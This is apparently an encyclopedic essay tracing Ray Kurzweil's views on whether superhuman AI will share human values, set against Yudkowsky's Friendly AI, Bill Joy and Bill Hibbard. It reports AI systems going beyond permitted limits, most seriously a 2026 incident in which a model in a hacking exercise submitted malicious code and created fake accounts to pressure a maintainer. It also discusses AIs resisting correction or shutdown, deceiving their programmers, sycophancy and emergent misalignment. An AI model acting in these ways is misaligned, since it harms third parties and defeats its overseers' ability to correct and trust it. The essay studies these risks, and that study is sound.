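# Ray Kurzweil on whether superhuman AI will share human values, 2005 to 2026

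## Kurzweil's forecast and the idea of Friendly AI before 2005

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist, known for the first reading machine for the blind and for his long-range forecasts about computing. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to multiply their intelligence enormously by 2045 by merging with machines. Researchers now treat whether such machines would share human values as a question of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. A spam filter that deletes good mail is misaligned in a trivial way, and its owner can fix it. The worry is that nobody might be able to fix a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, once it has been built.

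When Kurzweil wrote at length in 2005 about whether superhuman AI would share human values, he could draw on his own theory of technological progress and on a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI. The theory and the proposal differ on how much time there will be to correct mistakes.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) based his forecast on the claim that any evolutionary process speeds up, because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. A single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-shaped curve in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Another method then takes over, and the overall trend keeps climbing. Kurzweil plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators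 and computers from the twentieth century. The time this measure took to double fell from three years before 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the time he wrote.

A small model explains why the growth rate should itself grow. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He next adds that spending on computing also rises exponentially, and the result is a double exponential. The curve that he fitted to the twentieth-century data is:

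calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives about 10^16 for 2023, roughly Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, and about 10^26 for 2049, roughly his estimate for ten billion brains. The curve is very steep but has a finite value at every date. Kurzweil insists that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the growth only looks like a rupture to people with today's brains.

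The law is easier to defend for computing than for progress in general. At a 2007 conference, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, objected that world economic output and life expectancy had grown steadily for a century with no sign of acceleration (Bailey 2007, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*). Kurzweil replied that his projections mainly concern information technology, and that economic statistics don't capture how much better products have become. He also grants that computing power alone is not intelligence. In 2005 he expected the necessary software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, with working models of all its regions by the mid-2020s.

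On this basis, Kurzweil forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that "strong AI", his term for AI at human level and beyond, would arrive by the end of the 2020s. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029 by conversing so well that a judge could not tell it from a person. He set the Singularity, a change so fast that unenhanced humans cannot follow it, at 2045. He calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy about 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. The world would by then be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000, so one year's production would equal a billion times the thinking capacity of humanity.

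Kurzweil forecasts that people will merge with this intelligence. He expected that by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells, called nanobots, could enter the brain through its capillaries and exchange signals with its neurons. The biological part of a person's thinking would stay as it is while the artificial part doubled in power every year, so the artificial part would predominate during the 2030s. By 2045, most human thinking would already run on machines, but Kurzweil would still call the result a human civilisation. His later claim that AI will carry our values relies on this forecast.

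Kurzweil's timetable depends on nanotechnology as much as on AI. In 2005 he expected full molecular manufacturing, which builds products atom by atom, to arrive around 2025, a few years before strong AI. That date has passed, and full molecular manufacturing does not yet exist.

### GNR, Bill Joy and relinquishment

Kurzweil treats the dangers of AI as part of a larger group known as GNR (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics). By robotics he means strong AI, with or without a body. Genetic engineering could let a terrorist make a virus that spreads easily, is often deadly and has a long incubation period. Nanobots are useful only in the billions or trillions, and the cheapest way to make that many is to have them copy themselves, so a failure to stop the copying could endanger everything physical. Strong AI might turn out not to be friendly.

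The best-known warning about all three came from Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalled meeting Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of the text of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers. The passage that troubled him most was one that Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. In Kaczynski's scenario, machines gain control without seizing it or being deliberately given it, because people let them make more and more decisions as they prove better at deciding. Eventually the system is too complex for humans to run, and switching it off "would amount to suicide".

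Joy's main concern was self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but a pathogen, a nanobot or an intelligent robot can make more of its kind. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, while GNR technologies (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics) would require mostly knowledge, and companies were developing them for profit. Joy rejected defensive shields as too slow to build and about as dangerous as the threat. He proposed relinquishment instead, which meant giving up the technologies that are too dangerous and certain kinds of knowledge with them. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons of 1972 and 1993. He admitted that verification would be hard, because GNR does not divide into civil and military work as nuclear technology roughly did, and inspectors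 would have to enter commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale.

In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted most of Joy's diagnosis, and he had often defended Joy against critics who thought such machines were a century away. He disagreed with Joy's remedy because of the "granularity" of what it would give up. Kaczynski wanted to renounce technology altogether, and Joy wanted to close off whole fields. Kurzweil would give up only particular applications within a field, an approach he calls fine-grained relinquishment.

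He opposed a broad ban for several reasons. He argued that nanotechnology was the end point of a drive towards smaller parts in every industry, so a government could not cancel it as a single project. Stopping whole fields would also abandon people with cancer and other diseases that the same research might cure, and any company or nation that stopped alone would ruin itself. Above all, a ban would push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise and responsible scientists would lack the tools to build defences. By 2005 he went further, arguing that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt progress on all these fronts, and that even this would probably fail because the secret work that survived would favour destructive uses.

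Kurzweil considered two limits appropriate: a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment, and a ban on replicators that carry their own copying instructions. Permitted machines would have to get those instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted regulators, defensive research and police surveillance. He found encouragement in the example of computer viruses, another new kind of self-replicator, which he said do damage worth far less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers.

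Joy's precedent is weaker against this position than it looks, because the states that signed the conventions gave up weapons but kept microbiology, which is close to what Kurzweil means by fine-grained relinquishment. Kurzweil's argument about underground work depends on how easy it is to work in secret, so it is convincing for pathogens but less so for anything that needs large, visible plants. His comparison with computer viruses offers little reassurance about AI, because no virus has been more intelligent than the people who write the defences. The specific limits he proposes all concern replication. On robots that outthink us, he repeats Joy's question of who is to say that they will "remain reliably friendly to mere humans", but does not answer it.

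### Friendly AI in 2001

Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to ensure that the first smarter-than-human AI would be good for people. On 3 May 2001, Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, published the introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* In 2005, Kurzweil judged the idea useful for discussion but no guarantee.

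Six weeks later, Yudkowsky (2001) published a full treatment, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, once it is advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He expected such a system to quickly improve itself far past the human level. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, and he advised designers to assume they could not restrain it by force.

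The theory begins with a warning against treating an AI as a strange sort of person. Resentment, ambition and the urge to rebel feel natural to us because evolution built the machinery for them over millions of years. That machinery does not appear in a program by itself, any more than pizzas grow on palm trees, to use Yudkowsky's comparison. An AI need not hate its makers or want to be free. But kindness and common sense are also products of evolution, and an AI will lack them unless somebody puts them there. Film villains are therefore misleading, because they direct attention to malice and away from the possibility of a mind with no feelings about people at all.

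Chains and prohibitions are therefore the wrong tool. They assume that the AI's nature works against the designer, but the designer is creating that nature and has no need to fight it. Yudkowsky compares the attempt to charging at a locked door and finding it ajar. The designer's task is to build an AI that wants to be friendly and still wants this once it can rewrite its own code. According to *What is Friendly AI?*, "you've already lost" if the AI ever stops wanting this.

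An example about a car factory shows why the AI would resist a later correction. Suppose that an AI able to modify itself has one absolute top-level goal, to paint cars green. The factory then decides to make red cars instead. The AI predicts that if its goal were changed to match, it would paint cars red. That outcome is bad according to its current goal, so it will try to prevent the change. It resists because it has a goal and can foresee what a different goal would lead to, not because of pride or an instinct for survival.

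Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as it treats its beliefs. If a programmer types that the sky is blue, a sensible AI takes this as evidence from someone who probably knows, and revises its view when the programmer adds that the sky is dark at night. It can likewise treat a goal as a probable but fallible report of what the programmers meant. The AI then has a reason to accept a correction, because it provides more information about what the AI is already trying to do. But this structure has to be there early, because an AI with absolute goals will also resist being changed to make its goals open to correction. A young system is unlikely to resist its programmers successfully, but a mature one may.

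Yudkowsky thought that making AI friendly would take little effort compared with creating AI at all, though he allowed that nobody could yet say for certain that it would succeed. Sceptics imagined an AI that, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computer hardware and kills everyone in the process. Yudkowsky answered that everybody in the audience can see that this is unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood the judgement behind their reaction might need no compromises in its design. By his own account, however, the AI must also care about what it understands, and no program existed that could be relied on to do so.

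The goal of a Friendly AI was also unsettled. In May 2004 Yudkowsky revised the part of his theory about what such an AI should try to do in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, and joked that the new version would be out of date by late June. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had complained that the whole analysis ignored the importance of politics in making AI safe. Yudkowsky (2003) quoted this criticism in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil agreed at least on relinquishment. *Creating Friendly AI* marks both relinquishment and regulation with a minus sign in its list of policies.

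### Explosion or smooth acceleration

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky differed over speed. At the 2007 conference, Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in an "Accelerationist" school and contrasted it with the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he traced to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about machines that design their own successors without human help. According to Bailey, Yudkowsky held that the two ideas support each other but that neither requires the other. Kurzweil's acceleration is a trend across a whole economy, produced by countless projects. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop that could run inside one system, as each designer builds a better one. It could start during a decade of slow progress or fail to start during decades of fast progress. Yudkowsky illustrated the possible pace with a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, which would complete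 a year of thought every 31 seconds.

In 2005 Kurzweil accepted the logic of the self-improvement loop but disputed its timing. He argued that a hundred people from a shopping mall, asked to improve human intelligence, would not get far even with the blueprint in front of them, and that a machine that had just passed the Turing test would be in the same position. A hundred trained scientists and engineers would do better, and a machine equal to a million of them, each working at electronic speed, would do better still. In his view, machines would need time to acquire those skills, so he put sixteen years between a machine passing the Turing test in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He called the first part of that period an era of consolidation.

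The thought experiment is reasonable for a machine that resembles an average adult in every ability. It is less convincing if AI becomes expert at programming and AI research before it is average at everything else, because the loop depends on those two skills. Kurzweil expected machines to match the best humans in each field.

Which of them is right matters a great deal for the question of values. If capability rises over sixteen years through many systems, each a little stronger than the last, a badly chosen goal should first appear in a machine too weak to prevent engineers from correcting it and trying again. If the rise takes weeks, everybody may have to live with the goals of the first self-improving system. The exponential growth Kurzweil predicts also counts against him. *What is Friendly AI?* pointed out that more computing power makes AI easier to build but does not make friendliness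 any easier. Each year of growth therefore shortens the time left for the harder job.

Even if progress follows the smooth curve, unaided humans can keep up for only a limited time. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion that they could pull the plug. He still expected people to keep up, because they would have merged with the machines by then. The years he allows for correcting mistakes therefore depend on brain links arriving before machines outpace unaided humans.

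## 2005: why Kurzweil thought friendly AI could not be guaranteed

Kurzweil discussed Friendly AI in three short passages of chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, which covers the dangers of GNR. His claims grow stronger through the chapter. He first called proposals like Yudkowsky's useful for discussion, but held that nobody could yet devise a strategy to "absolutely ensure" that future AI would embody human ethics and values. Some ten pages later, he wrote that there would inherently be no absolute protection against strong AI. At the end of his recommendations for defence, he wrote that "no purely technical strategy" is workable, because a greater intelligence will always get round the measures of a lesser one.

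### What Kurzweil took from Yudkowsky

Kurzweil credited Yudkowsky with extensive work on designs and ethical rules that might keep an AI friendly after it gains the power to rewrite itself. In the main text, he quoted Yudkowsky's argument that because nobody can recall a self-improving AI, its makers must "get it right the first time" and its initial design must have "zero nonrecoverable errors". His endnotes cited both of Yudkowsky's 2001 texts and named two AI developers, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss, who had also worked on the problem.

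Yudkowsky had used these words in a table of assumptions for designers. In his account, a cautious forecaster assumes somebody can always shut down the first version, while a cautious designer assumes nobody can. He compared this with planning a toll bridge, where the accountant should allow for half the expected traffic and the engineer for ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The phrases therefore describe a safety margin, although Yudkowsky also thought a very fast rise to superintelligence was the most likely outcome.

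The word "nonrecoverable" matters because Yudkowsky considered programmer error nearly certain and therefore wanted an AI that would accept correction. Kurzweil did not discuss this part of the theory or name any feature of Yudkowsky's design that would fail. His objection was general and would count against any design.

### From viruses to nanobots to AI

The objection grew out of his work on nanotechnology, in which he had closely examined how safeguards fail. Under his central-server scheme, a self-copying machine destroys its copying code after each use. An attacker could alter the machine to keep the code and pass it to its copies. The designer could then give the machine too little memory to hold the whole code, but the attacker could add memory. The designer could also encrypt the code and make it expire, but Kurzweil pointed out that people had easily stripped such protection from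 music files. He concluded that each layer works only up to a certain level of sophistication, so defenders must stay ahead of attackers or, at worst, catch up quickly.

Against strong AI, he thought, defenders cannot keep up in this way. Kurzweil (2006) set out the reasoning a year after the book, in a journal of the Terasem Movement, an organisation that promotes extending human life through technology. It runs as follows:

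1. A defence has to be more intelligent than the threat it faces.
2. Nanobots can destroy rogue viruses, so nanotechnology can protect people from biotechnology.
3. Intelligent machines can defeat rogue nanobots, so AI can protect people from nanotechnology.
4. Nothing more intelligent than strong AI is available to protect people from strong AI.
5. If such a system is bent on destroying people, there is therefore not much they can do about it.

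The claim that no purely technical strategy is workable follows from this only if every technical safeguard is a defence of this kind, set up against an AI that is trying to get past it.

Kurzweil's own proposal was to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in the society from which AI will emerge. In the book he admitted that this sounded vague and was "certainly not foolproof". In 2006 he again conceded that it was not foolproof, and called it the best that people can do.

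A defence doesn't always have to outthink the threat. For example, no amount of intelligence will beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky allows for this in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay now on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thinks the exception offers little comfort, because people would face a superintelligence in fields they understand poorly, such as the workings of their own minds. They could see its whole strategy and still not understand why it worked. He and Kurzweil therefore largely agree about barriers.

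Kurzweil's defences also need more than intelligence. In the worst nanotechnology attack he could imagine, nanobots first spread unnoticed through living matter, using about one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. They then multiply where they are and destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. A defence would have to be in place beforehand, and he thought it would eventually have to copy itself too, so it would look exactly like the first stage of the attack and differ only in its purpose.

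The same problem arises when AI guards against nanobots. In an imaginary conversation in the book, Kurzweil promises that strong AI will help keep defences ahead of malevolent nanotechnology. When Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, replies, "Assuming it's on our side," Kurzweil answers, "Indeed."

### An AI that does not want to escape

The chain of defences applies once an AI already wants something harmful, whereas Friendly AI is meant to stop it from wanting that. Hibbard (2005) made this objection in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* in October, soon after the book came out. He quoted Kurzweil's sentence about greater and lesser intelligence and answered that it is untrue if people design the greater intelligence not to want to circumvent protective measures. In 2003, during the dispute over Yudkowsky's theory, he had similarly written that the proper place to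 ensure safety is in an AI's values.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave an example that helps explain why extra intelligence need not undo such a design. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would probably refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill. Greater intelligence would help him recognise the pill but would give him no reason to take it. An AI that wanted people to flourish would likewise have a reason to keep that goal as it rewrote itself, provided it could correctly predict the effects of its changes.

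The same principle applies to Kurzweil's remedy. He expects AI to take its values from the society that produces it, but that society is also a lesser intelligence. If a greater intelligence always escapes what a lesser one gives it, AI will escape these values too. If AI keeps them because they have become its own, it could keep values that engineers gave it for the same reason. The principle therefore gives no reason to prefer social influence to technical design. Kurzweil could answer that people will have merged with AI by then, but that is a separate argument.

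Hibbard also thought that Kurzweil was inconsistent about difficulty. Kurzweil admits that defences against engineered viruses and nanobots will be very hard to build, but concludes that people must build them anyway. Hibbard thought the same conclusion should apply to AI. He expected some people to build machines that broke the rules, so he proposed using compliant AIs to detect and eliminate the others. This would provide the defence against strong AI that is missing from Kurzweil's chain, since one strong AI can be a match for another. It works only if the enforcing AIs are themselves on our side. The MIRI essay adds the danger that several superintelligences with different goals would bargain with one another and leave humanity out.

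### A mistake that nobody can correct

Kurzweil could give a better reply, starting from his own remark that nobody can recall a self-improving AI. Hibbard's answer works only if the designers give the machine the goals they intended. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the machine will have no grudge against them, but it will resist correction for the same reason as the AI whose goal was to paint every car green. Once it is stronger than they are, they cannot fix the mistake. In this version of the argument, the greater intelligence carries out the lesser one's instructions, mistakes included, rather than escaping them.

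In 2001, for example, Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky objected in *Magical Categories* that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. It would not try to escape its values, because the pictures would satisfy them. Hibbard later moved on from hard-wired recognition of expressions, but even a better definition of happiness could contain an error that nobody notices in time.

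*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) is a debate about how likely such errors are. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, described an unstoppable genie that will enforce whatever goal people give it, with "no turning back". If told to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. Hibbard replied that reasonable people do not value such a future, so an AI with an accurate model of human values would not create it. He agreed that nobody can write those values down accurately, but said that linguists had also failed to write down the rules of language, and that programs had done better by learning statistically from large amounts of real speech and writing. He argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn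 what humans value.

Muehlhauser accepted the point about learning but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". He is right, since a con man may understand his victim's hopes very well and use that knowledge to rob him. Hibbard's comparison with language makes it plausible that a machine could learn what people value, but the designers would still have to make it care about those values.

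The danger of a permanent mistake is greatest if the first powerful AI arrives suddenly. Kurzweil forecasts a gradual rise, so he has more reason than Yudkowsky to expect technical work to succeed. Yudkowsky answers in the MIRI essay that practice on weak machines may not carry over to strong ones. An AI has to be quite capable before it can behave well to deceive its programmers, and it cannot seriously consider overpowering them until it has a real chance of succeeding. Even if AI improves gradually, there will be a first time when failure is fatal.

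### No guarantee, or no method at all

The 2005 passages contain two claims that need different evidence. The weaker claim, that no method can guarantee a friendly superintelligence, is well supported. Yudkowsky and colleagues accepted that nobody can guarantee the outcome of an AI's actions, but they hoped for strong guarantees about what it is trying to do. They compared this with inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Inspection cannot show that the machine will win, but it might show that the machine searches for winning positions. Even this limited assurance could fail in practice. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a discussion forum post, points out that people will make compromises and errors when they build a design that is provably friendly on paper, so the finished system will not be provably friendly.

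But the weaker claim settles little, because engineers cannot absolutely guarantee a bridge either. People need to know how likely failure is and how bad it would be. Yudkowsky says in the MIRI essay that he is not asking for proof or certainty. He would accept an AI that could carry out some vital superhuman task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks present methods fall far short of even that standard.

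To support the stronger claim that no technical approach can work, Kurzweil would have to show that engineers cannot shape an AI's goals. He showed only that barriers fail against a cleverer opponent. The danger of a permanent mistake makes the task harder and failure much worse, but it does not prove that every design will contain one.

The word "purely" allows a milder reading, in which technical work is necessary but not enough. Kurzweil's recommendations partly fit this reading. He wanted support for research into defensive technologies for strong AI to grow substantially as strong AI came nearer. Yet he wrote that the measures on his list would be inadequate against a dangerous AI, and his primary strategy relied on the values of society.

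### Yudkowsky's present conclusion

Yudkowsky has since lost his early optimism and is now more pessimistic than Kurzweil. In the MIRI essay he describes two routes to a safe superintelligence and considers both unworkable for now. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want if they knew more and thought further. He believes human values are too complicated for anyone to teach to a machine correctly on the first attempt. The other is to build an AI that does not fully share our values but lets us correct it or switch it off. Allowing this conflicts with almost any goal the AI might have, because a machine that is off cannot pursue its goal. MIRI researchers looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself, but they did not find one.

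Kurzweil wrote that intelligence is inherently impossible to control, whereas Yudkowsky does not claim that aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work. In his view, the problem is that they have no such textbook and only one attempt.

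In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that building superintelligence in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. Developers train modern AIs rather than designing them part by part, so they cannot reliably choose the goals that result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task with launching a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth and often cannot repair after launch. Critics reply that the book relies on analogies instead of making testable predictions, and that today's language models already behave helpfully and show a good grasp of human values. That behaviour is evidence for the critics' view, but it comes from systems that people can still correct.

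Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people must stop building towards superintelligence. Yudkowsky did not always think so. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay about his younger self, he recalls that in 2001 he did not say "Stop" even after he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI. He now holds that restraint by the leading developers would only give people more time, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. Kurzweil rejects such a halt and puts his hope in AI that shares the values of the society that builds it.

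## 2005 to 2026: the claim that AI will reflect the society that builds it

Although Kurzweil thought that nobody could guarantee a friendly superintelligence, he expected AI to carry human values. He gave most of his reasons in one paragraph of *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that technology is most likely to embody widespread human values in an open free market, where each step of progress needs market acceptance. He also argued that strong AI was emerging from many separate efforts and would become part of civilisation's infrastructure, and eventually of human bodies and brains. "As such," he wrote, "it will reflect our values because it will be us." He admitted that the argument was subtle.

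Kurzweil has kept the conclusion for two decades but changed which reasons he emphasises. In 2014, after the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had warned that AI could threaten civilisation, he responded in an essay for Time. He wrote that films show one or two groups fighting for control of "the AI", but real AI was already in "1 billion or 2 billion hands". He expected groups of people to keep coming into conflict, each with AI's help, but said that violence had fallen steeply over the centuries. He argued that the most important safeguard was to improve "our human governance and social institutions". He wrote mostly about people using AI against one another and hardly addressed Hawking's worry about AI that surpasses people. One technical safeguard he mentioned, encryption to prevent unauthorised use, is also meant to stop people from misusing AI.

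By 2017 Kurzweil was stressing that AI comes from people. "This is not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars," he said in a talk that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. He said that people have always made tools to extend their reach, and that they will merge with this one. He made the same comparison in November 2026, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?*: "It did not come from Mars. We created that."

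### AI that learns from people

In 2005, Kurzweil's route to strong AI was reverse-engineering the brain. This would have tied AI only loosely to human values, because the general design of a brain does not determine what its owner cares about. The method that succeeded gives him a better argument, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and developers then train them further on examples and ratings of good answers. As Kurzweil said in 2017, the best way to get examples is to learn from people.

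The values that such models express in ordinary use look much as he predicted. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic sampled 700,000 conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for judgement rather than facts alone. Using a Claude model to label the values in each answer, they found 3,307 different values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9 per cent and transparency in 17.4 per cent. Claude usually supported users' values and resisted strongly in only 3.0 per cent of conversations, typically when a request probably broke the company's rules. Every value in two standard psychological catalogues of human values seemed to have an equivalent on the list.

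The company studied its own product and used that product as the judge, although human reviewers who checked a sample accepted 98.8 per cent of the labels. The results also match the "helpful, harmless, honest" framework that guides Claude's training, which is a bigger difficulty for Kurzweil. Huang and colleagues treat this match as a sign that the system behaves as its developers intended. The results therefore support the idea that developers deliberately shape an AI's values at least as well as they support the idea Kurzweil relied on, that AI inherits its values from society.

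One result from OpenAI helps to separate the two influences. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had learned to answer every request and had received no safety training. On 44 questions chosen to bring out bad behaviour, it scored 7 per cent for misalignment. The failures were of a few narrow kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Most of the model's decent behaviour therefore did not depend on safety training, which favours Kurzweil, though no company could responsibly sell a product with those failures.

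AI also reflects a society's vices. At the 2017 talk, a member of Senator Dick Durbin's staff raised the hostility that early AI experiments had absorbed from the internet. Kurzweil agreed that AI picks up biases from people. He said all the major companies were working to remove them, much as educated people learn to notice their own prejudices, and that AI could end up less biased than the people it learned from. His reply is sensible, but it means that whether AI has good values depends on which of society's traits engineers decide to keep.

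Further training can also unintentionally bring out the worst of that inheritance. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice from the same fields did not have this effect.

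In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four models that anyone can download. They trained each one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the responses were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent after training on good answers in the same fields.

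Both teams looked inside the models for a cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a "toxic persona". When they strengthened it in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model's answers became malicious, and when they weakened it in the corrupted versions, the answers became less malicious. Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the texts that most strongly activate such patterns. They found fictional villains, stories of domination and a lot of sarcasm, much of it on blogs and fan sites.

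Training on these human-written texts did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material led to misalignment in up to about 10 per cent of responses. Vetter and colleagues suggest that a model may already have learned the villain from the web, and that the later training attaches this character to its role as an assistant. They could not inspect the models' real training data, so the link to particular kinds of text is only a correlation.

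If they are right, the villain and the helpful assistant both come from our civilisation. Human writing supplies the characters that a model can play, and later training influences which of them the user meets. Kurzweil's point about origins would then be true but only somewhat reassuring. OpenAI also found, more reassuringly, that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused, though this remedy requires a model that its developers can still retrain.

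A model can also give the right moral answer and then act against it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running hacking exercises with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

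Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later recreated the exercise in simulation. In its reasoning, the model often treated its targets as simulated, on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. The setting was unusual, since the task itself was to break into a network. Still, the model had learned enough about human values to identify the harm, and it often attacked anyway. Muehlhauser had warned Hibbard about this gap between understanding human values and caring about them.

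### What users approve of

Kurzweil also argued that if AI advances in small steps and people must choose to use each new version, harmful products should fail in the market and helpful ones should spread. He contrasted this process with control through secret government programmes.

In April 2025, OpenAI put users' approval to something like this test, which it describes in detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company was updating GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. It trains its models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

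The company then tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April, four days after the release began.

User approval thus helped to cause the sycophancy and then to get it past OpenAI's checks. A thumbs-up records whether somebody likes an answer when they read it, and flattery is pleasant to read. OpenAI had conceded in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

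Kurzweil could fairly answer that small steps make quick repairs possible, and that this repair took days. But OpenAI acted because its staff watched the model over a weekend and decided that its behavior fell short of their expectations, not because customers had left for a rival. The company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery. The market filter worked here because staff applied a standard other than popularity. It would not have caught a fault that users liked and staff failed to notice. It also does little for people who are not customers, such as the victims of a fraudster who is happy with an AI that writes convincing lies.

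In 2017 Kurzweil acknowledged a similar problem with social media. He said that people can manipulate platforms and that platforms can amplify all kinds of human inclinations, but he judged the overall effect very beneficial. An overall benefit is not enough for a self-improving AI that nobody can recall, though it may be enough for a product that its maker can withdraw.

### The years before the merger

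The merger would make Kurzweil's claim true most directly, because if AI becomes part of a person's mind, no separate machine is left whose values could conflict with that person's. But Kurzweil predicts that human-level AI will arrive before the merger. His 2005 forecasts put brain links only about a year later. In 2017, when a questioner imagined people with connected brains in 2030, Kurzweil replied, "That won't be till 2035." He still expected human-level AI in 2029, so the gap had grown to six years, during which AI would be as intelligent as people but still separate from them.

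Kurzweil replies that the merger has already begun. In 2017 he called phones "brain extenders" and said that whether a device sits inside or outside the body is an arbitrary distinction. He has a good case for memory and knowledge, since people rely on a phone much as they rely on their own recall. But a phone doesn't make plans, so the user's aims determine how it is used. An AI agent that carries out a long task by itself chooses its own steps, and in the July incident Mythos 5 chose steps that nobody had approved. Putting the same agent inside a person's skull would not by itself give that person control over it.

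The values of a merged mind could still drift away from those of the original person. Kurzweil compares brain links to the growth of the neocortex about two million years ago, when our ancestors gained extra tissue and "put it at the top" of the brain's hierarchy. By this comparison, the artificial part would sit above the biological part, and he expects it to become far larger. He also adopts the idea of his mentor Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that a mind is a society, and says he often hears his own bickering. The parts of a merged mind could bicker as well, and the biological part might lose. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune quotes alongside Kurzweil, warns that after too many changes the person who remains "may not even be you".

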